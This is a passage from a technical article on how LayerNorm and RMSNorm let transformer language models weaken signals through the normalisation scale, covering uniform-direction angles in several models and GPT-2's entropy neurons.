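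In the last row, adding $(0, 0, 3, 3)$ doesn't change the first two entries, so under RMSNorm it is scale-only for the reader $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and reduces that reader's input from 1.155 to 0.943. Under LayerNorm, the same reader's input changes sign, because the addition raises the mean by 1.5 and LayerNorm subtracts this 1.5 from every entry, including the two that the reader uses. A non-uniform direction can therefore be scale-only under RMSNorm but read under LayerNorm.

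Unequal gains change which readers cancel on the uniform direction. With gains $(1, 2, 1, 1)$, a reader with weights $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ no longer cancels, because $1 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2 = -1$. A reader with weights $(2, -1, 0, 0)$ does cancel, because $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2 = 0$, even though its weights sum to 1. Checking whether the raw weights sum to zero can therefore give the wrong answer, so an analyst should merge the gain into the weights first.

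### How many scale-only dimensions there are

The rank $r$ of a reader is the number of independent directions it responds to. If $r$ is smaller than $d$ and no gain is zero, then under RMSNorm the solutions of $WGv = 0$ form a space of $d - r$ dimensions, and every non-zero vector in it is scale-only.

Under LayerNorm, the solutions of $WGPv = 0$ generally also form a space of $d - r$ dimensions, but one of these is the uniform direction, which has no effect on the scale. That leaves $d - r - 1$ dimensions that can change the scale without being read. The count is the same when a LayerNorm model of width $d$ is converted to an RMSNorm model of width $d - 1$, where a reader of rank $r$ has $(d - 1) - r$ such dimensions.

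If the mean of $v$ is zero, then $Pv = v$ and the conditions for LayerNorm and RMSNorm coincide. The zero-mean solutions of $WGv = 0$ therefore gate the reader under both, and they generally make up $d - r - 1$ dimensions. RMSNorm has one more dimension, which can be the uniform direction when $W\gamma = 0$. Otherwise it is a direction with a non-zero mean whose uniform and zero-mean parts send opposite amounts to the reader. The example's $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ is such a direction. It is the sum of $(½, ½, ½, ½)$, from which the reader $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ gets 1, and $(-½, -½, ½, ½)$, from which it gets −1. LayerNorm removes the uniform part, so the reader gets only the contribution from the zero-mean part, which is no longer cancelled.

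The word "generally" excludes readers for which some combination of the rows of $W$ equals the inverse gain. Such a reader uses one of its $r$ dimensions on a direction along which LayerNorm's output never varies, so its effective rank under LayerNorm is $r - 1$. It therefore has $d - r$ scale-only dimensions, as many as under RMSNorm. In this case, every scale-only direction under RMSNorm has zero mean.

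The difference of one dimension is tiny for a single reader in a real model. An attention head in GPT-2 XL has query, key and value matrices with 64 rows each, so their combined rank is at most 192 in a stream of 1,600 entries. If they reach that rank, the head has 1,407 scale-only dimensions, and with RMSNorm it would have 1,408, less than 0.1% more. LayerNorm therefore hardly reduces the capacity for gating. A model might still use the uniform direction more than the many alternatives, but there is no algebraic reason for it to do so.

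### Readers that share a scale

The many readers in a layer all receive the same normalised stream. In GPT-2 XL, an attention layer has 25 heads, whose query, key and value matrices have 4,800 rows in total. An MLP layer reads the stream through 6,400 rows, and the unembedding has one row for each of 50,257 tokens. A direction is scale-only for a whole layer if it meets the same conditions when $W$ is the matrix formed by stacking all the layer's readers.

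If the stacked matrix has rank $d$ and no gain is zero, $WGv = 0$ only when $v = 0$. The layer as a whole then has no exact gate under either kind of normalisation, because any direction that changes the scale is read by at least one of the layer's components. This includes the uniform direction under RMSNorm, which may be an exact gate for one or several heads but not for every component.

The scale also cannot affect only one head, because all the heads share it. If an earlier layer writes a large vector that head B reads and head A does not, the existing inputs to both heads shrink by the same factor, but B also receives the new content.

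A zero gain is an exception to the full-rank argument. If $\gamma_i = 0$ under RMSNorm, coordinate $i$ adds to the scale and the gain then removes it, so it gates every reader of that layer exactly. Under LayerNorm, one zero gain isn't enough, because adding to a single coordinate also changes the mean, which LayerNorm subtracts from every other coordinate. Two zero gains would be enough, since a model could add to one of the coordinates and subtract the same amount from the other. Very small gains produce approximate gates in the same way. One very large coordinate can also set the scale, and *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers in language models rescale all the other features through RMSNorm.

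Without zero gains, gates for a whole layer have to be approximate. The best candidates are the directions with the smallest singular values of $WG$ under RMSNorm, or of $WGP$ under LayerNorm. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along a set of perpendicular directions, so a direction with a very small one changes the scale while adding little to what the readers receive. The smallest singular value of $WGP$ is always exactly zero, but it belongs to the uniform direction, which is inert and should be left out of a search for gates. Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2's unembedding has several other directions with singular values near zero, and that entropy neurons write to them.

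How small does the response have to be? Suppose that the stream contains a signal of length $q$, to which the reader responds with strength $s$ per unit of length. A write of length $a$ goes in a direction to which the reader responds with strength $\varepsilon$. Normalisation divides both contributions by the same scale, so the ratio of unwanted content to signal is

$$\frac{\varepsilon a}{s q}$$

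This ratio grows in proportion to $a$ while the signal shrinks, so a gate that works well when $a$ is moderate can fail when $a$ is large. Halving the signal takes a write about 1.73 times as long as the stream, by the formula in the next subsection. If the signal makes up a tenth of the stream's length, the reader must then respond to the gate's direction less than about $1/170$ as strongly as to the signal's direction to keep the unwanted content below 10% of the signal.

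### How strongly a gate acts

Let $n$ be the length that counts for the scale, which is $\lVert x\rVert$ under RMSNorm and $\lVert Px\rVert$ under LayerNorm. Let $a$ be the length of a scale-only write, measured in the same way. If the write is at right angles to the stream, the new length is $\sqrt{n^2 + a^2}$ by Pythagoras. The numerator has not changed, so the write divides everything the reader receives by

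$$\frac{\sqrt{n^2 + a^2}}{n} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2}{n^2}}$$

In the four-dimensional example, $n^2$ is 12. The vector $(3, 3, 3, 3)$ has squared length 36, so under RMSNorm it divides the signal by $\sqrt{1 + 3} = 2$. The vector $\sqrt{6}\,(0, 0, 1, -1)$ has squared length 12 and divides the signal by $\sqrt{2}$.

| Length of the write relative to the stream | Share of the signal that remains |
|---|---|
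| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 89.4% |
| 1 | 70.7% |
| 1.73 | 50% |
| 3 | 31.6% |
| 10 | 10% |

Small writes perpendicular to the stream barely act as gates, because the effect depends on the square of $a/n$. To reduce a signal to a tenth, a write must be ten times as long as the rest of the stream. When there are several perpendicular writes, their squared lengths add, so three writes each as long as the stream halve the signal.

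A write's effect on the scale also fades as later layers add content. If a write as long as the stream leaves 70.7% of the signal, and the rest of the stream then triples in length while staying at right angles to the write, the signal is about 95% of what it would be without the write. The newer content also shrinks the signal after normalization, but it would do so without the gate.

The same geometry appears in work on other kinds of residual connection. In *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) study layers that make each update perpendicular to the current vector and then restore the vector's original length. In their simplest variant, an update of length $a$ rotates a vector of length $n$ by the angle $\arctan(a/n)$. The cosine of that angle, $1/\sqrt{1 + a^2/n^2}$, is the share of the signal remaining, as given in the table. We can therefore describe scale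 gating as rotating the stream away from what the reader uses.

The blog post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* points out that GPT-2's layers receive only normalised vectors, so lengthening a vector without changing its direction cannot change what an MLP layer does with it. The post concludes that researchers can interpret directions without worrying about their magnitude. A comment under the post objects that the argument applies only when the stream contains nothing but that one direction. When the stream contains other content, lengthening one component changes the direction of the whole stream, which changes the input to every layer that reads from it.

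LayerNorm and RMSNorm can respond differently to the same zero-mean write when the stream's own mean is large. For example, suppose the stream is $(6, 2, 2, 2)$ and the write adds $\sqrt{6}\,(0, 0, 1, -1)$. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 3, so $n^2$ is 12 and 70.7% of the signal remains. Under RMSNorm, $n^2$ is 48 and 89.4% remains. A large component along the uniform direction therefore weakens signals under RMSNorm and makes other gates less effective.

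Gradients can miss this effect. *Transforming Rank* (2026) splits the derivative of RMSNorm into division by the scale and a projection that removes the stream's current direction. The projection leaves a write at right angles to the stream unchanged, and if the write is scale-only, the reader's weights then map it to zero. Before the write, the gradient in its direction is therefore zero, even though a large write would weaken the signal considerably.

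*Transforming Rank* also defines a version of RMSNorm that gives the same output but treats the scale as a constant when computing gradients, which removes the projection. A scale-only direction then has no gradient anywhere, even where the gate is already active. Comparing the ordinary gradient with this one would separate a direction's influence through the scale from its direct influence, at least for small changes.

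### Strengthening a signal

A perpendicular write can only make the stream longer, so it can only weaken signals. In general, if $\phi$ is the angle between the stream and a scale-only write, the signal is divided by

$$\sqrt{1 + 2\,\frac{a}{n}\cos\phi + \frac{a^2}{n^2}}$$

This is less than 1 only when the cosine is negative and $a$ is smaller than $-2n\cos\phi$. The stream must already have a component along the gate's direction, and the write must cancel some of it. The best write cancels this component exactly, which multiplies the signal by $1/\sin\phi$. A larger write brings the component back with the opposite sign. At twice the best amount, the signal is back to its original strength, and beyond that it is weaker.

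The four-dimensional example contains such a component. For the reader $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, the last two entries of $(3, -1, -1, -1)$ only increase the scale. Adding $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ sets them to zero and raises the reader's input under RMSNorm from 2.309 to 2.530.

Large gains require large standing components. If the component has 60% of the stream's length, removing it multiplies the signal by 1.25. Doubling the signal requires removing a component with about 87% of the stream's length, or three quarters of its squared length. A model that strengthened signals on some tokens in this way would therefore have to keep them weak on most others.

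A neuron could both strengthen and weaken signals relative to their usual level without a separate component for cancelling. Suppose that it writes to a scale-only direction and is partly active on nearly every token, so its average output is a standing component. Readers then receive weaker signals than usual when the neuron is more active than usual, and stronger ones when it is less active. Any output at all still weakens the signal compared with none.

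Trained models do contain large components that hardly vary with the text. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, describe one in hybrid language models, which replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers. Each recurrent head stores its memory of earlier tokens in a matrix, and in the models studied, an RMSNorm then normalises what the head reads from that matrix. In five models, between 69% and 99.7% of the memory's squared size lay along one fixed direction per head. Ma and colleagues prove that after normalisation, the component along that direction acts as a bias and sets the gain of everything else. Replacing this component with its average over other prompts raised the error by only 0.002 nats per token, so it contains very little about the prompt.

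That normalisation acts on the output of a single head rather than on the residual stream, but the algebra is the same. Here the large component is also a read direction, because it reaches the next layer as a bias. A constant that the next layer can absorb works nearly as well for gating as one it does not read, since it changes the scale without adding information.

### Softmax and the other all-ones vector

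At the unembedding, a direction can count as scale-only even if it changes every logit. The model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, so the probabilities stay the same. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5. Dividing the logits by 2 halves the gaps between them, which changes the probabilities to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%.

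A direction that adds the same amount to every logit therefore influences the prediction only through the scale. For the unembedding, the condition under RMSNorm relaxes from $W_U G v = 0$ to

$$W_U G v = c\,\mathbf{1}_V$$

for any number $c$. Here $\mathbf{1}_V$ is a vector of ones with one entry per vocabulary token, which is 50,257 entries in GPT-2. Under LayerNorm, $Pv$ takes the place of $v$ and must not be zero. The relaxed condition adds at most one dimension of exact gates. Even that would require $\mathbf{1}_V$ to be a combination of the columns of $W_U G$, which is unlikely by chance, since there are far more tokens than columns. Approximate solutions are easier to find. To look for entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues therefore measure how much a neuron's effect varies from logit to logit instead of how large it is.

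$\mathbf{1}_V$ is easy to confuse with the uniform direction of the stream, especially because analysts often remove both in the same step. Stolfo and colleagues centre both GPT-2's readers and its writers over the stream's coordinates. They also subtract each unembedding column's mean over the vocabulary, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Centring over the vocabulary is just as valid with RMSNorm, but centring over the stream's coordinates is not, because it would delete weights that affect both the scale and what the readers receive.

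In an RMSNorm model, the uniform direction of the stream can gate the final prediction only if $W_U\gamma$ is a multiple of $\mathbf{1}_V$. This means each token's unembedding row, weighted by the gain, must add up to the same number, which need not be zero.

### What the bias leaves behind

LayerNorm adds its bias $\beta$ after dividing by the scale, so the bias's contribution to the logits, $W_U\beta$, does not change with the scale. GPT-2 has no other bias on its logits. As an exact gate raises the scale, the part of the logits that depends on the text shrinks towards zero, and the prediction approaches $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\beta)$.

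In GPT-2, the final LayerNorm's bias favours common words. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed this bias and compared the model's average prediction with the word frequencies in its training corpus, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In GPT-2 Small, removing the bias raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83. The amount the bias adds to each token's logit also had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency. A very large scale should therefore push GPT-2 Small towards predicting common words regardless of context. The bias has a much weaker effect on predicted word frequencies in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, removing it raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17, so the prediction at a very large scale may look less like a list of common words.

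With RMSNorm and no bias in the output layer, an exact gate shrinks every logit towards zero, so the prediction tends to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Any preference for common words has to come from the stream, so the gate weakens that too. Gates for the whole unembedding are only approximate, however, so as the gate's own content comes to dominate the stream, the logits approach $\sqrt{d}\,WGv/\lVert v\rVert$ rather than zero. The prediction is then close to uniform only if the entries of this vector are nearly equal across the vocabulary.

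The bias also determines whether a gate can change which token comes first. Suppose the text contributes logits of 4, 0 and 0 to three tokens and the bias contributes 0, 1 and 2. The totals are 4, 1 and 2, and the first token gets 84% of the probability. If a gate quadruples the scale, the text contributes only 1, 0 and 0, the totals become 1, 1 and 2, and the third token leads with 58%. Without a bias, the logits would go from 4, 0 and 0 to 1, 0 and 0, and the first token would still lead, though its probability would fall from 96% to 58%. An exact gate in a bias-free RMSNorm model can therefore make a prediction less confident but cannot reorder the tokens, while a gate in a LayerNorm model can reorder them if it changes the scale enough.

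Biases in the middle of the network have a comparable effect. For example, an MLP neuron might have a bias of −1 and output zero whenever its input is negative. A normalised signal of 1.5 gives it an input of 0.5, so it is active. If a gate halves the signal to 0.75, the input is −0.25 and the neuron outputs zero. Changing the scale cannot remove a signal by itself, but because the bias sets a fixed threshold, a moderate change in scale can switch a neuron off.

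A threshold can also come from the stream, in which case a gate affects it differently. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports a component in the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 that stays the same across texts and makes up a fixed share of the stream as the stream grows. Removing this component made MLP units fire more often, and amplifying it made them fire less often. Changes of equal size in other directions had far smaller effects, which suggests the units respond to the component itself and not mainly to the scale.

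If such a component, rather than a bias, supplied the −1 in the example, a gate that halved the signal would also halve the threshold. The neuron's input would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, so the neuron would stay active. The source of the thresholds in an MLP layer therefore determines whether a gate only weakens the layer's neurons or turns some of them off.

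## Whether trained models use the uniform direction

Only an RMSNorm model could use the uniform direction as a gate, and it would have to write a large uniform component into the residual stream to do so. The angle between the stream and the uniform direction shows whether that component is large enough.

If $\theta$ is the angle between the stream and the uniform direction, the uniform component makes up $\cos^2\theta$ of the stream's squared length. Any part of the model that doesn't read this component then receives a signal $\sin\theta$ times as large as it would if the component were absent.

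| Angle to the uniform direction | Squared length along it | Share of the signal that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 100% |
| 80° | 3% | 98.5% |
| 65° | 18% | 91% |
| 45° | 50% | 71% |
| 30° | 75% | 50% |

Halving a signal requires an angle of 30 degrees with the uniform direction, or 150 degrees if the mean is negative. Even dividing it by 1.1 requires an angle of about 65 degrees.

### Angles in seven language models

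Gupta and colleagues also measured this angle in their experiment with seven models and a million tokens of Wikipedia text. The table below gives the average angles before normalisation from their preprint. The last two columns are calculated from each model's width and average angle.

| Model | Normalisation | Average angle | Reported spread | Spread expected by chance | Squared length at the average angle |
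|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.48° | 3.20° | 1.43° | 4.0% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.63° | 1.84° | 1.27° | 0.004% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.88° | 1.84° | 1.27° | 0.0004% |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.74° | 1.68° | 0.90° | 0.05% |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.27° | 1.58° | 0.90° | 0.02% |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.47° | 0.15° | 0.90° | 0.009% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.01° | 0.15° | 0.90° | under 0.0001% |

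In six of the seven models, the average angle to the uniform direction is within 1.3 degrees of a right angle. Of the seven, only the two Llama models could gate through that direction, and at their average angles this would weaken a signal by less than 0.01%. For a token at 88 degrees, the loss would be only 0.06%.

A stream unrelated to the uniform direction would give nearly the same averages by chance. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The angle between them therefore has a standard deviation of about $57.3/\sqrt{d}$ degrees, or 0.9 degrees for a stream of 4,096 entries. The averages for GPT-J and Llama-2-7B are 1.4 and 0.6 standard deviations from 90 degrees, respectively.

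The angles after normalisation are also close to 90 degrees, but they don't show what mean subtraction did, because Gupta and colleagues measured them after the gain and bias were applied. Before those steps, the angle for LayerNorm is exactly 90 degrees. We can tell from the vector lengths that the measurements came after them. In GPT-2 XL, the vectors leaving the first normalisation layer of each block have an average length of 21.4, but without the gain and bias their length would be 40.

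### The exception, GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, the angle between the residual stream vector and the uniform direction averages 101.5 degrees, eight standard deviations from the 90 degrees expected by chance. The vector's entries have a negative mean, about a fifth of their standard deviation in size. This uniform component makes up 4% of the vector's squared length, so including it when computing the scale would raise the scale by only 2%.

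GPT-2 XL cannot be using this component, since each of its LayerNorms deletes it. The component might have arisen as a side effect of how the weights are updated, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Because the loss does not depend on the component, the gradient with respect to the stream always sums to zero over the entries, so plain gradient descent would never change the column means of a writer's weight matrix. But optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight, after which the updates need not sum to zero. The mean can then drift, and the loss provides no gradient to correct it. GPT-2's embedding matrix also serves as the unembedding, and the gradients it receives in that role can change the mean too.

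The uniform component would matter if someone replaced GPT-2 XL's LayerNorms with RMSNorms and changed nothing else. The scale would rise by only 2%, but the normalised vector would gain a uniform component with about 20% of its length. The layers that take this vector as input were trained without that component. For the other LayerNorm models in the table, the new component would have at most about 2% of the vector's length at the average angle.

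### Angles during training

The preprint covered only finished models. Gupta and colleagues added a controlled comparison during training in the conference version, published in March 2026. They trained models with GPT-2's architecture at four sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, once with LayerNorm and once with RMSNorm. Both versions of each size used the same data (OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training set) and the same training conditions. The two smaller sizes trained for 100,000 steps and the two larger ones for 50,000. They ran a million Wikipedia tokens through each model at checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards and measured the angles again.

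The average angle stayed at about 90 degrees at every checkpoint, with either kind of normalisation. These results add four RMSNorm models to the two Llamas and provide the only comparison between models that differ solely in normalisation. The 1-billion-parameter LayerNorm model also stayed near 90 degrees, so LayerNorm and GPT-2's architecture do not by themselves produce the lean in GPT-2 XL.

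*Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) argues that the mean over a layer's units is zero at initialisation, which makes LayerNorm and RMSNorm formally equivalent there. In a network of finite width, the mean still fluctuates slightly around zero, but training has no large component along the uniform direction to remove. Gupta and colleagues therefore show that training did not build up such a component.

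Gupta and colleagues also measured the angles between the streams and two random vectors, one as long as the uniform vector and one of a different length. An angle does not depend on length, so these amount to two random directions. The streams were on average at 90 degrees to both, and they saw no significant difference between these angles and those to the uniform direction.

### Whether mean subtraction is redundant

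Gupta and colleagues argue that subtracting the mean would be justified if LayerNorm models had a large uniform component before normalisation, or if RMSNorm models had one throughout. They found neither, except in GPT-2 XL, and conclude that mean subtraction is unnecessary in both training and use. They therefore recommend RMSNorm.

The recommendation may well be right, but the angles are weak support for it. Chance predicts right angles, so the test was likely to give this result whether or not the models use the direction. Gupta and colleagues concede in the preprint that a large component would have been more surprising. The random controls support the same conclusion. If being nearly perpendicular to the stream made a direction dispensable, almost all of the 4,096 coordinate directions in Llama-3-8B would be dispensable too, but the model would not work if they were all removed.

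A small component rules out strong gating, but it doesn't rule out using the direction to store information. In a stream of 4,096 entries, each direction has on average only 1/4,096 of the squared length, and layers that read the stream can have large weights for the uniform direction. One could test for this use by deleting the uniform component before every normalisation layer of a trained RMSNorm model and measuring the rise in loss. Gupta and colleagues report angles but no experiment of this kind. The loss would probably rise very little, since any single direction is a tiny part of the stream, but that is a guess.

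For LayerNorm models, a better argument needs no measurement. The conversion by Jiang and colleagues centres the writers, which makes the subtraction unnecessary, and it also works for GPT-2 XL, despite the 101-degree angle. This shows that the subtraction can move into the writers' weights, but not that training would go equally well without it.

Centring can change what a network learns. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) compares multilayer perceptrons trained for 175 epochs with LayerNorm and with RMSNorm. In networks with residual connections, the input vectors to every linear layer were shorter with LayerNorm. The effect was modest, since the lengths in these networks were all between about 240 and 270, and every model reached 100% training accuracy. The networks were also not language models, so the result is only a reason not to assume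 that training is identical with and without centring.

Language models perform well without mean subtraction, which is the best evidence that they don't need it. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek as families that use RMSNorm. Classical vision transformers still use LayerNorm. Whether mean subtraction is redundant in those models is less settled, and the one relevant measurement gives different results for vision and language models.

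### Variance before the final normalisation

Shirodkar and Narayanan's inverse-gain test concerned the output of the final normalisation layer, but they also examined the stream just before that layer. They found the direction in which the stream varied least across tokens and compared it with the uniform direction. The cosine between the two was at least 0.955 in the Pythia models and between 0.01 and 0.06 in self-supervised vision transformers, which learn from images without labels.

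Unlike the inverse-gain result, this one does not follow from algebra, because LayerNorm has not yet acted on the stream at this point. Shirodkar and Narayanan conclude that training to predict tokens pushes the uniform direction towards low variance, while self-supervised training on images does not.

"Pushes" may be too strong. The loss in a LayerNorm model doesn't depend on the uniform component, so training doesn't directly favour reducing it. The other directions may simply have grown during training while the uniform direction grew little. But the loss doesn't depend on the uniform component in the vision models either, so this alone doesn't explain why their results differ. Perhaps those models have some other direction that varies even less. The test identifies only the direction that varies least, so the uniform direction would score near zero even if it came second. The vision models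 also differ from Pythia in their data and architecture, so the difference in results need not come from the training objective.

The finding concerns variance, which a large component would not affect if it were the same on every token. Shirodkar and Narayanan also do not report the corresponding cosines for RMSNorm models. In those models, low variance along the uniform direction would be evidence against its use as a gate that varies with the text.

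### What the reported spreads measure

The spreads in the preprint could extend the variance finding to the Llama models if they describe variation between tokens. The Llama spread of 0.15 degrees is a sixth of the chance value, which would mean about 1/36 of the variance expected by chance. Gupta and colleagues describe the figures as averages across all layers, but do not specify whether the spread is over tokens, layers or both.

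The stream lengths in the same preprint suggest that the reported spread measures variation between tokens within a layer, averaged over the layers. GPT-Neo's streams have an average length of 812 and a spread of only 40. Streams grow with depth, so the spread should be much larger if it included differences between layers. The preprint also plots the angles of individual tokens in a single layer, where Llama-3-8B has a much narrower peak than the LayerNorm models.

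Other features of the figures are harder to explain. GPT-Neo and Pythia-1.4B have exactly the same spread, and so do the two Llama models. Normalisation barely changes the spread, which for GPT-Neo is 1.84 degrees before and 1.82 or 1.84 after. LayerNorm deletes the uniform component and the gain then creates a new one, so there is no obvious reason for the spreads before and after to match. The measurement procedure may be contributing to the spreads.

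The reported spreads also seem to conflict with the variance finding. They are about 1.5 times the chance value for Pythia-1.4B and 1.8 times for Pythia-6.9B. If they measure variation between tokens, the uniform direction would be more variable than an average direction, whereas Shirodkar and Narayanan found it to be close to the least variable direction in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. Both could be true, since the models differ and one measurement covers all layers while the other covers only the end of the network. But until someone publishes the angles for individual tokens, the 0.15-degree figure is poor evidence that Llama models actively avoid the uniform direction. The averages and the single-layer plots are enough to show that ordinary tokens are far from 65 degrees.

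### First tokens and delimiters

An average over a million tokens could still hide a few tokens with large uniform components. Suppose one token in a thousand lay at 30 degrees, where the uniform direction halves the signal, and all others lay at 90. The average would fall by only 0.06 degrees, but the spread would rise to 1.9 degrees, which is much easier to notice. If the Llama figure of 0.15 degrees is a spread over all tokens, at most about six tokens per million could lie at 30 degrees in a typical layer.

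The first token of a text is the obvious candidate for an exception, because its stream is unusually long. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 models with LayerNorm, the first token's stream is nearly ten times as long as those at other positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports a ratio of about 14 in two RMSNorm models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first token's stream has a length of about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20, which falls to 248 by layer 27.

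The preprint's averages may include very few such tokens. For Llama-3-8B, it reports an average length of 12.1, a spread of 3.2 and a maximum of 549. The maximum suggests that the sample included at least one of these long streams. But Llama-3-8B was trained on windows of 8,192 tokens, and a single token of length 549 in each window would produce a spread of about 5.9, well above the reported 3.2. Unless the extreme lengths occur in only a few layers, the reported spread seems to leave out most first tokens. The limit of six tokens per million may therefore not apply to first tokens.

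No one seems to have published a measurement of the uniform component on first tokens in an RMSNorm model. Gupta and colleagues do not report this component separately for first tokens or for delimiters such as full stops and line breaks.

A large uniform component is unlikely wherever the extra length comes from massive activations, which are huge entries in a few coordinates. A vector with a single non-zero entry has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the uniform direction, so the angle between them is 89.1 degrees when $d$ is 4,096. If four coordinates held 99% of a stream's squared length, the angle could not fall below about 82 degrees, even if all the other entries were equal and had the same sign as the large ones. The uniform component would then reduce any signal by less than 1%. A stream with equal entries in some coordinates and zeros in the rest would need more than 700 non-zero coordinates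 to reach 65 degrees.

Measuring the component directly would be easy. Many models place the same marker at the start of every text, and a token's stream depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the marker's stream is the same in every text. Consistent with this, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports no variation in the first stream's length across eight prompts. The measurement has to include the marker, because *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that massive activations disappear without it in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One forward pass per model would then give the first token's angle with the uniform direction at every layer. Measuring the angle for delimiters would still require a sample of real text.

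## Entropy neurons in GPT-2

GPT-2 changes the scale through directions other than the uniform one, which it cannot use because its LayerNorms remove it. The best-documented case is a small group of neurons in the last MLP layer. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It adds $nw$ to the residual stream, where $n$ is its activation, a number that varies from token to token, and $w$ is its fixed output vector.

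### Large weights with little effect on the logits

Only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after the last MLP layer, so a neuron in that layer would most obviously affect the prediction by raising some logits and lowering others. In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2 that have unusually long output vectors but hardly change the logits. They speculated that these neurons might act as regularisers by adding a constant bias to the residual stream.

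Gurnee and colleagues independently found the same neurons in 2024. When they raised these neurons' activations, the entropy of the prediction changed more than it did for other neurons. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the vocabulary, so it is low when the model is confident. The researchers named them entropy neurons, but did not establish how they work or what they do on ordinary text.

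The length of the vectors is puzzling because language models usually train with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that do not help reduce the loss. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suspected that the neurons were useful in some way that was not directly visible in the logits.

They began with a score for finding such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small:

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

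Here $u_t$ is the unembedding's weight vector for token $t$, and the variance is over all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Each term is the cosine between the neuron's output vector $w$ and one token's weights, so the length of $w$ doesn't affect the score. The score is high for a neuron that promotes a particular set of tokens, and low for one that adds nearly the same amount, or nearly nothing, to every logit, which barely changes the softmax output.

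A few neurons had both a very low score and a long output vector, and Stolfo and colleagues picked six of them to study more closely. One is 11.2378, or neuron 2378 in layer 11, which is the last of the model's twelve layers because the numbering starts at zero.

### Frozen-scale ablation

A low score shows that a neuron has little direct influence on the prediction. To find out whether it has an indirect influence through the scale, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron in two ways. Let $x$ be the final stream for some token and $\bar n$ the neuron's average activation over a sample of text. Replacing the activation with this average changes the stream to

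$$x' = x + (\bar n - n)\,w$$

The neuron's total effect is the average absolute change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathcal{L}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x')\big)\Big|$$

A frozen-scale ablation makes the same replacement but continues to divide by the standard deviation of the original stream. This gives the direct effect:

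$$\text{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,\mathcal{L}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(x)\big) - \mathcal{L}\left(W_U\left(\gamma \odot \frac{x' - \mu(x')}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right)\right)\right|$$

The two formulas differ only in the divisor, $\sigma(x')$ or $\sigma(x)$. Both subtract the mean of the new stream, so any uniform component in $w$ cancels. The quantity $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$ estimates the share of the neuron's effect that passes through the scale.

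For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a neuron whose output the unembedding maps to zero. Suppose also that ablating this neuron lowers the scale by 20%, and ignore the bias.

| | Logits | Loss if the first token is correct | Loss if the second token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 3, 1, 0 | 0.170 | 2.170 |
| Ablated, scale frozen | 3, 1, 0 | 0.170 | 2.170 |
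| Ablated, scale recomputed | 3.75, 1.25, 0 | 0.100 | 2.600 |

Ablating the neuron changes nothing when the scale is frozen, so its direct effect is zero. When the scale is recomputed, ablation changes the loss by 0.07 or 0.43, depending on which token is correct. These two changes have opposite signs. The formulas use absolute values because such changes could otherwise cancel, making a neuron that helps on some tokens and hurts on others appear to have no effect.

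Stolfo and colleagues compared the six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. Total and direct effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons but showed no significant difference for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Roughly 80% of the effect of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons passes through the scale, though this share varies between model families.

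They chose the ratio over the size of the indirect effect because a neuron with a long output vector that strongly promotes one token also changes the scale, so its indirect effect can be large. Its direct effect is large too, which keeps the ratio low.

Replacing an activation with its average measures only the part of a neuron's influence that varies with the text. If a neuron had the same activation on every token, the replacement would change nothing and both effects would be zero, even if the neuron greatly enlarged the scale. The six neurons have an effect in this test, so they cannot be only the constant bias that Katz and Belinkov suggested, but they may also contribute a constant amount to the scale.

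### The unembedding's effective null space

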